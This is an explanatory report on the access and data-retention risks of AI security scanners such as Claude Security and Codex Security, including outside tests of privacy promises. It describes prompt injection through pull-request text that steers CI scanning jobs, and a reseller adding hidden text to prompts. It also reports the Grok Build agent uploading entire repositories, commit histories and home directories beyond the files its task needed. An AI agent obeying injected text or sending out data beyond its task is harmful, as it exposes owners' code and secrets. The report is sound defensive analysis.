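# AI security scanners as a new exposure of confidential code and secrets

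## What is an AI security scanner, and what access does it need?

An AI security scanner uses a large language model to read a program's source code and report vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker could use to steal data or take over a system. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI each offer one, called Claude Security and Codex Security respectively. According to *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, OpenAI's guide to its security products, Codex Security has covered more than 30 million code changes across more than 30,000 codebases.

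Most companies keep their source code confidential, and passwords and keys are often stored in or near it. A scanner's model has to read the code to find mistakes in it, so the owner must give the scanner access. These products then send the code to a model on another company's computers.

### Repositories, pipelines and secrets

A software team keeps its work in a repository, which holds a project's current files and the full history of changes to them, recorded as commits. If a developer deletes a password from a file, the old commit still contains it, and anyone who can read the repository can find it. Many teams keep their repositories on a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab, where the owner decides who can read or change them.

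A developer proposes a change to the code by opening a pull request, which has a title, a description and a comment thread. Colleagues read it before accepting the change. In a public repository, strangers can open pull requests too. A new pull request usually starts the continuous integration (CI) pipeline, a set of automated jobs that build and test the program on a temporary machine.

Those jobs often carry secrets. A secret is any string that grants access, such as a password or a private key. A token is a secret that software presents to a service in place of a person's login, usually with limited permissions and often with an expiry date.

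Programs reach a language model through a model API, an interface that accepts text over the network and returns the model's answer. A tool that asks a model about a file therefore sends the file to the API. Each request includes a key that identifies the account to bill. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, such as those that open files, run commands or post comments, and that uses the results to choose its next step. Claude Security and Codex Security are both agents that open files as they work.

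### Matching patterns and following data

Automated scanners existed long before language models. A rule-based scanner compares code with patterns written by experts. One rule might flag every place where a program builds a database command by joining pieces of text, because an outsider who controls one of the pieces can insert their own command (an SQL injection). The scanner can run on a team's own machines with no network connection, and it gives the same results each time it scans the same code.

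Many serious mistakes don't match any pattern. For example, a web page might show a customer an invoice. One file reads the invoice number from the web address, another fetches the invoice, and a third contains the function that checks whether the customer owns it. If the page never calls that function, any customer can read everyone's invoices by changing the number, yet no single line looks wrong. The better rule-based tools trace data between files, but they look for kinds of mistake that somebody has already described, and a general rule can't specify who should see which invoice.

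A language model can often work that out from the names, the comments and the way the rest of the program behaves. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* promotes the scanner on this basis, saying it traces data across files, and even across repositories, to find flaws that rule-based tools miss. OpenAI's *Codex Security* likewise contrasts the model's reasoning and tool use with signature matching. This approach requires broad access to code. A Claude Security customer with a large codebase can limit a scan to one folder, but Claude can still draw context from the rest of the codebase. The customer can also add whole repositories for Claude to read but not report on.

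An AI scanner's findings also vary from run to run. The news article *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path* reports OpenAI's warning that a finding can disappear from a later scan even though nobody has fixed it. That is one reason to scan repeatedly and to keep older, rule-based scanners. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* keeps those scanners in the CI pipeline alongside the model, and its *Security guidance* describes a plugin that combines both methods, with a simple text match on every edit and a separate model review afterwards.

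### One scan, from installation to report

To set up Claude Security, the customer first gives it access to the code. If the code is on GitHub, an owner of the customer's organization installs the Claude GitHub App, a software account with access to the repositories the owner selects. For code on GitLab, Bitbucket or another host, the customer enters the repository's address and a token that can read it. One project can include eight repositories. Codex Security connects to GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security setup*, the customer chooses a repository, a branch, an environment (the configuration of a machine that can run the program) and a history window (the range of past commits to examine). A longer window gives the model more context, but also more of the commit history, where deleted secrets survive.

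The scanner then reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes where an attacker could enter, which parts of the system trust each other, and where the sensitive data is. The customer can correct it, because the code alone does not show how the company has deployed the program or which risks it has accepted. Claude Security customers can also upload architecture documents. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends editing the threat model first when findings miss the areas that the customer cares about. A good threat model is thus a short, accurate guide to a system's weak points, and it is stored on the vendor's service.

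The scanner then runs a baseline scan. Claude Security takes minutes or hours, depending on the size of the code. Codex Security starts from the newest commits and works backward through the history window, which can take a few hours. Both products then examine new commits as they arrive. Claude Security has no fixed schedule, and how much code it rereads depends on the risk and complexity of the change. The customer has therefore granted access that lasts until someone withdraws it.

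The two products differ most at validation, the check that a suspected vulnerability is real. Codex Security tries to reproduce the attack in an isolated environment, often a container, which is a disposable, sealed-off setup holding the program and everything it depends on. If the customer supplies a working environment, OpenAI promises in *Codex Security now in research preview* to test the running system and produce working proofs of concept, small programs that carry out the attack. Running the code is a good way to separate real vulnerabilities from false alarms. In a security sprint on OpenAI's own systems, agents reproduced 19.5% of findings at runtime, and the false-positive rate after this step was 0.81%, according to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*. However, OpenAI was testing its own services, and its engineers had already worked through missing dependencies and configuration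 differences. Validation will probably be less effective for a customer whose environment only partly works.

Claude Security relies on Claude to reread its own findings in several stages before the customer sees them. Anthropic does use a container in OSS Scanner, its free service for open-source projects. According to The Hacker News's *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026), a project's maintainers supply a file that installs everything in advance, so the agent can work without internet access. Codex agents also run with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An environment realistic enough to test an attack may contain credentials, and an agent with an open connection could send them out.

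The customer receives a list of findings. Each Claude Security finding gives the file and line numbers, a severity, how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw, and the model's reasoning for why the flaw is real. A Codex Security finding includes code excerpts, often the path that data takes through the program, and the validation output. Both products also suggest a patch. In Claude Security, a "Fix" button opens a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write one. Codex Security drafts a patch that a person can turn into a pull request. A human decides whether to accept the patch.

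### A reviewer inside the customer's own pipeline

The other common arrangement runs the scanner in the customer's CI pipeline, where it reviews each proposed change before anyone merges it. OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* gives a full example for GitHub. When a developer opens or updates a pull request, a job starts on a temporary machine and copies the repository, including its history. This job holds the OpenAI key and has read-only permission on GitHub. It runs Codex in a read-only sandbox, which prevents Codex from altering files, and instructs it to look for security problems in the change. Codex writes its review as plain text, which a separate job posts as a comment. That second job can write to the pull request but never receives the key. A misbehaving agent therefore cannot change anything on GitHub directly, but its text still ends up in the comment.

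Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the manual for a plugin with the same name as the hosted product, describes a similar job that reviews the change, posts suggested fixes and can block the merge. The plugin also runs on a developer's own computer.

The agent's software runs on the customer's machine, but the model does not, so the code the agent reads leaves the customer's systems in requests to a model API. When OpenAI published the source code of its command-line scanner, the industry analyst Mitch Ashley remarked that the company had "open-sourced the client and kept the scanner". Customers have some choice over who receives the code. For example, Anthropic's plugin can send its requests through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of Anthropic.

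Vendors also run pull-request reviewers on their own servers. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes one that reads each change in the context of the full codebase and comments on individual lines. The customer doesn't need to store a model key or maintain a job, but grants the vendor's app access to the repository, as with Claude Security.

### What each form asks for

The table sets out the permissions of the two main forms, taking Claude Security on GitHub and OpenAI's example CI job as the models.

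| Access | Hosted scanner | Reviewer in the customer's CI | Why the tool asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | Every repository that the customer connects | The repository under review | To follow data from file to file |
| Write code | Part of the GitHub App's permissions | None | To save a suggested patch |
| Write comments and pull requests | Part of the GitHub App's permissions | Yes, in the separate posting job | To report findings and propose fixes |
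| Network | The vendor must be able to reach the Git server | The job must be able to reach the model API | To fetch the code, or to send it to the model |
| Model key | None, since the vendor runs the model | The customer's own key | To identify the account that pays |

Finding vulnerabilities strictly requires only read access. OX Security, a scanner vendor, marks read access to code as required and write access as optional. OpenAI's *Set up the GitHub Enterprise app template in ChatGPT* similarly starts with read permissions and adds write permissions only where a feature needs them.

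Ready-made apps tend to request more access because one app serves several products. The Claude GitHub App requests permission to read and write code, issues (GitHub's discussion and bug threads) and pull requests. According to Anthropic's *GitHub Actions*, Claude needs these permissions to modify files, answer in issues and create pull requests. A GitHub customer who wants only scans therefore still grants the write access that other Claude features use, while a GitLab customer provides only a read-only token. OpenAI's standard connector requests even more, according to a list that a user posted on the company's forum in *Agent unable to write to GitHub (e.g., make a PR)*. That list also includes write access to "actions" and "workflows". Workflows are the files that define the CI pipeline, and anyone who can rewrite them can usually reach the pipeline's secrets.

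A scanner's access also depends on the type of token it uses. GitHub explains that when an app acts on behalf of a user, it can do no more than that user could. When the app uses its own installation token, only the app's permissions limit it, so a thief who obtains that token can do whatever the app can do in the repositories the token covers, even if the employees who use the scanner have limited rights.

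Running the scanner in CI adds a new secret, the model key. Anthropic advises customers to create a credential for the scanning job alone. A later version of OpenAI's CI instructions passes the key only to the scanning process, not to the step that installs software. Scans on a developer's own machine have no such separation by default. Local Codex Security scans run with the user's permissions and do not pause for approval, and OpenAI tells users to remove unrelated credentials before scanning.

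### What can be lost, and how

An AI security scanner puts source code and secrets at risk. The secrets include those in current files, old commits and the environment of CI jobs, as well as the tokens and keys that the scanner itself uses.

The list of unfixed vulnerabilities is easier to overlook, because the scanner creates it. A finding describes where a flaw is and how to exploit it, sometimes with a working demonstration, and it stays dangerous until somebody fixes the code. The scanner's makers can accumulate many such findings. The Hacker News reported that by October 2026 Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software projects and had reported a little over 6,000 of them to the maintainers. Some of the rest are surely false alarms, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell which.

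Code, secrets and findings can get out by three routes. One is through the company that receives them, which may keep or leak them. Its retention terms limit what it keeps, but not every product offers the strictest terms. Claude Security, for example, does not support zero data retention, a promise to store nothing after answering. A break-in can expose data even under the best terms. Researchers who broke into CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, also gained the access that its customers had granted it.

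An attacker can also steal confidential code and secrets through the tool, without touching the vendor. The model reads whatever is in the repository or pull request, including any text an outsider has written to steer it, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic warns that anyone who can add text or code to a pull request's branch can steer its CI job, make it run that code and send model requests using the job's credential. It advises using the job only where the customer trusts everyone who can push changes. By default, the job fails on pull requests from forks, which are copies of a repository that outsiders control. *Claude Code Security Review*, Anthropic's guide to a separate CI reviewer, states that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection.

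Finally, a scanner can expose confidential information with no attacker involved. Anyone who can see a pull request can read the comments Codex Security's reviewer leaves on it, and in a public repository Anthropic's CI job can disclose an unfixed vulnerability through its review, summary or stored report. Inside a company, when the owner of a Claude Security project leaves, the project passes to a colleague, who can then read its findings even for repositories the colleague has no permission to open on GitHub.

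## Where does the scanned code go, and who keeps a copy?

A single scan can leave copies of the same code with several companies. A hosted scanner clones the full repository and sends parts of it to a model in prompts, which the company running the model may log. The findings also contain excerpts of the code, and a scan on a developer's own computer leaves reports and session logs there too. These copies have different holders and different deletion rules.

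### From the clone to the prompt

Hosted Codex Security scans repositories that the customer has connected to Codex Cloud, the remote version of OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Admin Setup* guide, the remote agent runs in a hosted container with the codebase. Claude Security also fetches the customer's repositories over the network. A container usually lasts no longer than its job, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a deletion date for the copied code in its help page on the scanner.

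When the scanner runs on the customer's own machine, the cloned repository stays there, but code is sent out in prompts. An agent usually resends its earlier steps with each new request, so one file can be sent many times during a scan. Even a small scan may send out code from the rest of the repository. Anthropic says its plugin's agents read the whole repository for context even when the user asks about a single commit.

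On its product page, Anthropic advertises the plugin as "keeping all code inside your environment". The clone and the reports do stay there, but the prompts do not. In the manual, Anthropic tells anyone who runs the plugin from the command line to name the provider that "receives your code". In July 2026 the AI monitoring company Arize compared the documentation of five coding agents in *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* and concluded that the agents differed in how closely they kept to the files a task required. SpaceXAI's Grok Build had been uploading entire repositories.

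Customers can often choose which company receives their code, and the retention terms depend on that choice. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, the cloud company processes the data under its own terms. Google Cloud also sells a version that Anthropic manages under Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's command-line scanner can send requests through Amazon Bedrock, the inference provider Fireworks AI, or OpenRouter, according to the instructions that Socket's *@openai/codex-security* reproduces. OpenRouter forwards each request to another company that runs the model, so choosing it adds at least one more company that handles the code.

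### How long the provider keeps the prompts

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of all use of its API to detect customers who break its rules. The logs may contain prompts and responses, along with the output of classifiers, automated systems that label content as harmful or harmless. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Some features store a separate copy to work. The Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces for developers, keeps each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off.

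Anthropic's standard retention period for its API is similar. The November 2025 version of its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* commits the company to deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy. The more recent *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default. However, that statement is part of an explanation of how individual features store data, and the page refers customers without a special arrangement to the standard policy, so they should plan for 30 days.

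A stricter rule for the most capable models applies to hosted Claude Security, whose scans run on a Claude Mythos model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos and Fable models among those that need extra safeguards, and the company keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default. This lets it detect misuse that no single request reveals, such as an attacker sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, automated systems examine the stored data, and by default no employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter.

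If Anthropic's safety systems flag a session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. Arize reports that Anthropic keeps the classifier scores for seven years. This exception probably matters more for vulnerability scanning than for most uses of a model, because a request to find a flaw and explain how to exploit it looks much like an attacker's request. Anthropic warns users of the plugin that the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable models flag some scan requests, which Claude Code then sends to an Opus model. The manual does not specify whether such a flag also permits the two-year retention. A customer with strict rules about its code should get an answer in writing before the first scan.

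The longest default retention period that Anthropic documents is six years, and it applies to transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' own computers. Large customers can retrieve these transcripts, along with other records of their employees' use of Claude, through Anthropic's Compliance API. Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years unless the customer has set a finite retention period of its own. The Claude Security plugin runs inside a Claude Code session, so the transcript of a scan run on an employee's laptop, including whatever code the agents read into it, can remain long after the ordinary API logs are gone. The Compliance API does not capture local sessions that run under zero data retention.

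### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise about storage. Under the arrangement for its API, Anthropic does not keep prompts or responses on disk or in other lasting storage after it returns the answer. The code still travels to Anthropic's computers, where the model processes it. Someone who later breaks into the provider's log storage will not find the customer's prompts, but ZDR does not protect against someone who can observe requests as they arrive. It also does not affect copies outside the provider, such as reports on a developer's laptop. A company that does not want to send its code to a provider has to run the model in-house.

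The promise has exceptions, and the two companies draw them differently:

- **Law and misuse.** Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it, and the two-year period for flagged content applies even under ZDR. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company promises that its staff cannot see customer content under ZDR, apart from images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. But OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people review it.
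- **Features that need storage.** Anthropic's batch service, which processes large numbers of requests in the background, keeps data for 29 days. Files that a customer uploads stay until someone deletes them or they expire, and containers in which Claude runs code can hold data for up to 30 days. OpenAI's batch, file and stored-conversation services do not qualify either.
- **Models.** Mythos and Fable models are not available under Anthropic's ordinary ZDR arrangement unless Anthropic expressly authorizes it.
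- **Short-lived technical copies.** OpenAI may keep an encrypted, partly processed form of a prompt on its model servers for up to 24 hours, so that it can answer the next similar request faster. When a developer runs a request in the background, OpenAI writes the response to disk for about ten minutes.

Customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement can have their code stored by accident. If a ZDR customer uses an Anthropic feature that the arrangement doesn't cover, Anthropic generally processes the request and stores the data under that feature's own policy. An engineer who moves an in-house scanner to the batch service, a natural choice for thousands of files, would take the code out of ZDR without seeing an error message. Under full ZDR, OpenAI overrides any request to store a response. Its less strict option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customer content out of the abuse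 logs but leaves storage features working normally.

Neither company lets customers turn on ZDR themselves. OpenAI customers need prior approval and must accept additional conditions. Anthropic's customers apply through its sales team, and Anthropic enables ZDR for one organization at a time, so a new subsidiary or department with its own account starts without it. For Claude Code on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic limits ZDR to accounts it judges qualified. A customer's ZDR arrangement doesn't cover Claude Code sessions in which an employee signs in with a personal account or uses a key from another organization. Administrators can force employees to log in through the right organization, and a company that relies on ZDR should do so.

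Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have been building a compromise between zero data retention (ZDR) and safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. A copy of the code still exists for 30 days, but the customer holds it. Anthropic's automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Under OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

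### The hosted products and their local versions

None of these ZDR arrangements extends to hosted Claude Security. Anthropic also switches the product off for any organization that uses customer-managed encryption keys, which let a customer cut off access to its stored data. The companies most careful with their data therefore cannot use the hosted scanner. Anthropic directs customers who need ZDR to the plugin, which uses the models in the customer's own Claude Code account. These customers give up the hosted product's continuous monitoring and also Mythos scans, which Anthropic offers only in the hosted product.

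OpenAI's terms for hosted Codex Security are harder to establish, because its help page on the scanner does not mention retention. In *Admin Setup*, OpenAI grants zero data retention to Codex on the command line and in code editors, and applies ChatGPT Enterprise's retention policies to the rest of Codex. Those policies probably cover hosted Codex Security too, since it runs on Codex Cloud, so OpenAI could keep the customer's records for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance*, ChatGPT keeps conversations until the user deletes them, unless the owner of an Enterprise workspace sets a retention period. The shortest period available is 90 days, according to OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory. OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them.

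Deleting stored sessions may not be simple either. In *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user zorimo asked for a way to erase old sessions. One person suggested looking in the archived chats, but another user looked there and found only a button to restore them. These are reports from individual users in June 2026, and OpenAI may have added a delete option since.

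| Product | Who receives the code | Provider's copy of the prompts | ZDR | Where the findings are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted Claude Security | Anthropic | At least 30 days | No | Anthropic's service |
| Claude Security plugin | The provider behind the user's Claude Code account | Up to 30 days on Anthropic's API, longer if flagged | For eligible organizations and models | A folder on the user's machine |
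| Hosted Codex Security | OpenAI | Probably the ChatGPT workspace's policy | Not in OpenAI's list for Codex | OpenAI's service |
| Codex Security command line | OpenAI, or another provider that the user picks | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's API logs | For approved customers | A folder and a database on the user's machine |

For the local tools, the login determines which terms apply. OpenAI's command-line scanner accepts either a ChatGPT login or an API key. If a developer's machine has both, an interactive scan prompts the developer to choose, but an unattended scan uses the API key. The same command can therefore send the same code under the company's API contract on one machine and under a developer's ChatGPT subscription on another.

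### Why the findings need as much protection as the code

Source code is valuable to an attacker, but finding a usable flaw in a large program takes skill and time. Someone who steals a scanner's findings gets flaws that are already identified and sorted by severity. The thief can start with the "critical" entries, which on Claude Security's scale are flaws that anyone on the network can exploit without logging in.

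Findings that a team has closed can be just as useful to an attacker. In Claude Security, a customer can dismiss a finding as a false positive, a duplicate or an accepted risk, and the finding stays in the project with any notes the customer attached. An accepted risk is a real flaw that the company has chosen not to fix, so an attacker who reads those entries learns which weaknesses will probably remain. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Codex Security also keeps records of suspected flaws it could not confirm in its sandbox, so that developers can check them for real vulnerabilities.

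People who cannot open a repository may still be able to read a scanner's findings about it. GitHub controls who can open a repository, but Claude Security has its own roles. A project's owner can share it with individual colleagues or the whole organization, and administrators can grant a permission called "View all projects". When Anthropic moved customers to a new version of the product in 2026, it warned that people with this permission would be able to see projects that had been private, including findings for repositories they cannot open on GitHub. A company might restrict its payment code to five engineers and still let a larger group read about that code's worst flaws. During the move, Anthropic also copied the findings to new projects and archived the originals. Because it retired the old version on November 23, 2026, customers can no longer open those originals or export anything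 from them.

Customers who use local tools have to protect the findings themselves. OpenAI's scanner writes reports with source excerpts and steps for reproducing the attack, and keeps a history of scans in a database on the same machine. Its session logs can contain source code and credentials. OpenAI's instructions on Socket require the results folder to be outside the repository, so that nobody commits the report with the code. Anthropic's plugin writes its reports into the folder where the user started it, usually the repository, and adds a file that makes Git ignore them, but Anthropic warns that some packaging and deployment tools don't read that file. A developer who scans a web application and then publishes it could put the vulnerability report on the public server.

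Findings spread further when teams connect the scanner to their other tools. Claude Security can send new findings to a Slack channel or to the issue tracker Jira. OpenAI's scanner can create an issue in Linear, another tracker, for every finding in a scan, with code snippets included. Publishing the same scan twice creates a second set of issues. The tracker's access rules and retention periods apply to these issues, which remain even if the customer later deletes the scan.

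### Training and retention are separate questions

Training on code differs from storing a copy because it uses the code to adjust a model's internal parameters, which deleting a log can't undo. OpenAI and Anthropic both rule out training on business data by default. OpenAI has not trained on data from its API since March 1, 2023, unless the customer opts in, and it makes the same default promise for ChatGPT Enterprise and Business. Anthropic promises never to train on enterprise data without explicit permission. Neither promise limits storage. OpenAI's table of API services lists "No" for training in every row, but retention ranges from none to "until deleted".

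Individual subscriptions work differently. As of July 2026, according to Arize, OpenAI could train on what individual ChatGPT subscribers sent to Codex unless they opted out. Anthropic asked individual Claude Code users during setup whether to allow training. It kept their data for 30 days if they declined and for up to five years, in de-identified form, if they agreed. Removing the link to an account gives source code limited protection, because the code often names the company that wrote it.

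These consumer terms matter because individuals can use both scanners. OpenAI offers hosted Codex Security on ChatGPT Pro, and Anthropic's plugin runs on any paid Claude plan. A contractor who scans a client's repository with a personal subscription may be allowing the provider to train on the client's code, even if the client's own enterprise contract with that provider forbids it.

### Code that belongs to someone else

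The contractor may also be breaking the scanner's terms. Anthropic allows customers to use hosted Claude Security only on code that they or their company own and have all necessary rights to scan. It excludes code that third parties own or license to the customer, such as open-source projects outside the company's own codebase. Anthropic's rule for the plugin is looser and lets users scan code that they own or have permission to test. OpenAI uses nearly the same wording for its command-line scanner.

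A single repository often contains code with different owners, such as a supplier's library under a confidential license or code that a partner shared for one project. Anthropic promotes the plugin's full scan as covering "code you didn't write", which is useful because a flaw in a library is dangerous whoever wrote it. But a supplier who licensed its code in confidence has not agreed to have it kept in the model provider's logs, and may not know about them. Before the first scan, the customer should check which directories contain such code and whether the license allows another company to process it. Excluding a directory from a Claude Security scan may not be enough, because Claude can still read code outside the scan's scope for context.

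## Do retention promises hold when someone tests them?

A customer cannot look inside a provider's storage to see whether it has deleted a prompt. In 2026, researchers ran two tests of privacy settings from the outside. One recorded everything a coding agent sent from a computer. In the other, a team at the security company Dragos put fake secrets into nearly two million prompts and watched for anyone using them. Both tests found data going where customers had no reason to expect it. Neither tested an AI security scanner, so the results show how such promises can fail but don't show that any particular scanner leaks.

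### What Grok Build sent

Grok Build, the coding agent from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), runs on a developer's computer and sends the files it reads to a Grok model, much as a local scanner does. In July, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) recorded the traffic of version 0.2.93 for *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*. The agent encrypts its traffic, so the researcher routed it through a proxy, a program that passes requests on to the internet, and made the computer trust it. The proxy could then decrypt each request and log its destination, its size and the server's answer. Every file in the test repository had a unique marker, so the researcher could tell from the traffic which files had left the computer.

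Grok Build read a settings file containing a fake API key and a fake database password, and sent both to the model exactly as written. Any agent that doesn't strip out secrets first would do the same, because the model needs the text. But Grok Build also uploaded the text to a cloud storage bucket, in an archive of the session.

A separate upload was much larger. In a session on a 12 GB repository of random files, the agent opened none of the files. It sent 192 KB in requests to the model and about 5.5 GB to the storage service, and it was still uploading when the researcher stopped recording. The uploads continued even after the account had used up its free allowance of model requests.

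In another run, on a real project of 47 files, the researcher told Grok Build to reply "OK" and open nothing. The agent uploaded the project anyway, as a Git bundle, a single file that packs a repository together with its commits. The researcher extracted the bundle from the recorded traffic, cloned it, and found the full commit history and the marker from a file the agent had never opened. Any passwords that had been deleted from the files but remained in the history would have been uploaded too. A second project gave the same result.

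In a comment on cereblab's page, a user called wetlink reported the same behavior in an identical copy of the program. Wetlink's log listed 339 queued uploads from four repositories, and in one session the program had treated the user's entire home directory as a repository. Willison, in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes another user who ran the tool in a home directory and saw it upload SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and a password manager's database. These are individual reports, but they fit the recording, in which the server accepted every upload.

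Grok Build had a setting called "Improve the model", which a cautious user might turn off to keep code private. When a researcher did so, the agent still uploaded the whole repository, because the setting controlled only whether the company could train on the data.

### How SpaceXAI responded

The uploads stopped about a day after publication, without users installing anything new. According to Arize, SpaceXAI's server had started sending an instruction to skip them. The upload code stayed in the program, so the company could presumably turn it back on in the same way. Users can also block the uploads in a configuration file, and wetlink found that this worked even when other settings forced uploads on.

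SpaceXAI also pointed users to a new `/privacy` command. The researcher tested it and found that it changed what the company retained but did not reduce what the program sent.

The company responded on X and did not publish a security advisory. It said it never retained code from teams with zero data retention (ZDR), and Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had already uploaded. Arize found no independent audit of the deletion. SpaceXAI then released Grok Build's source code and, Willison reports, wrote that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected". If the company meant the "Improve the model" switch, the recording contradicts this claim. It may have meant another setting, such as the block in the configuration file.

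The recording shows that the agent sent the code and the server accepted it, but not whether SpaceXAI trained on it or an employee looked at it. The fake passwords did not look like real keys, so the program might still filter out keys in a recognizable format. The researcher did not test files that Git ignores, where many developers keep their passwords. The researcher tested only one version of the program, through a consumer account.

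### Nearly two million planted secrets

A traffic recording can't show what happens to data after it reaches the first server. HD Moore, chief research officer at Dragos, investigated what happens next and reported the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). The test used canaries, which are fake secrets with no legitimate use, so any attempt to use one shows that someone has read it.

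From July to November, the team sent prompts containing canaries (fake secrets) to widely used AI services. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the canaries included keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, passwords for remote login, unique web links and references to private code repositories. Each canary went into one prompt to one provider. Dragos controlled whatever the canary led to, so when someone tried one, the team could look up the exact prompt, model, route and privacy setting.

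Dragos also mapped the routes its prompts took, as described in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each request included a link to an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its address. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wraps the error message from the company behind it, so the layers reveal the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

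The canaries exposed theft at three inference providers, none of which knew about it until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest breach, an attacker stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. The attacker tested some keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to add new users to keep access. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. The providers were processing real customers' requests alongside the decoys, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

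Resellers on one AI inference marketplace compete to run each customer's request, and the cheapest offer wins. Some resellers exposed customers' data without any break-in by turning on request logging and reading what came through. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes a person in France, working from a Mac on home broadband, who took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. They also tested several of the leaked AWS keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

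Another seller added about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of hidden text to every prompt. If a scanner's requests went through such a seller, a company unknown to the customer could influence which vulnerabilities the model reports.

### The lab that opened the links

A Chinese AI lab fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models between July and October. It fetched them from about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR). The lab also fetched links from prompts sent to US companies that host its models.

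Someone posted the link from one prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the prompt was sent. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on six devices. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy of the rest.

Dragos did not name the lab in its original post, but Reuters later reported that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). The news report *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarizes the explanation MiniMax published on November 24. The company's security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has disabled this on the routes it has confirmed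 and deleted the stored links. Apart from the visits to the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

That explanation would account for the automatic visits, and perhaps for the Feishu message too, since a log of complete links could have supplied it. MiniMax also conceded that it kept part of some requests that carried a ZDR flag. But the explanation does not cover the finding that matters most for source code. After the visits to the links stopped on October 22, someone using a Git program on another cloud service tried to clone private repositories mentioned in the prompts. This happened only with prompts to MiniMax's models. MiniMax did not comment on those attempts or on the Feishu message.

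The Hacker News reported that one large US provider also returned to the links, as MiniMax had, and was still crawling one of them more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### Why a privacy flag can fail

A customer who uses a router deals only with the router. The router passes the prompt to a provider, which may pass it on to a reseller or to another company that runs the model. Each company has to decrypt the prompt to handle it, so each can read all of it. The router can comply with the ZDR flag by storing nothing and choosing providers that have promised the same, but it usually can't see whether they keep that promise. A company that receives the request through secret forwarding has promised the customer nothing. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, concludes that customers control only the first step of the route. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian,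 sells a tool that blocks secrets before they enter a prompt, but the route tracing supports this conclusion.

OpenAI's command-line scanner can send its requests through OpenRouter, which by default may pass them to providers that store data. A customer who wants zero data retention (ZDR) has to ask for it in the request's settings. Turning off training in the OpenRouter account excludes providers that train on prompts, but not providers that store prompts without training on them.

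A privacy flag also can't protect a request that an attacker copies on arrival. In the largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies points out that this is Dragos's interpretation of the pattern and that none of the three providers has confirmed it. If Dragos is right, deleting the requests on time would not have protected them.

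An unrelated break-in shows that such access is possible. NEAR AI (2026) disclosed that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the software that runs models on its servers. On November 8, the intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode.

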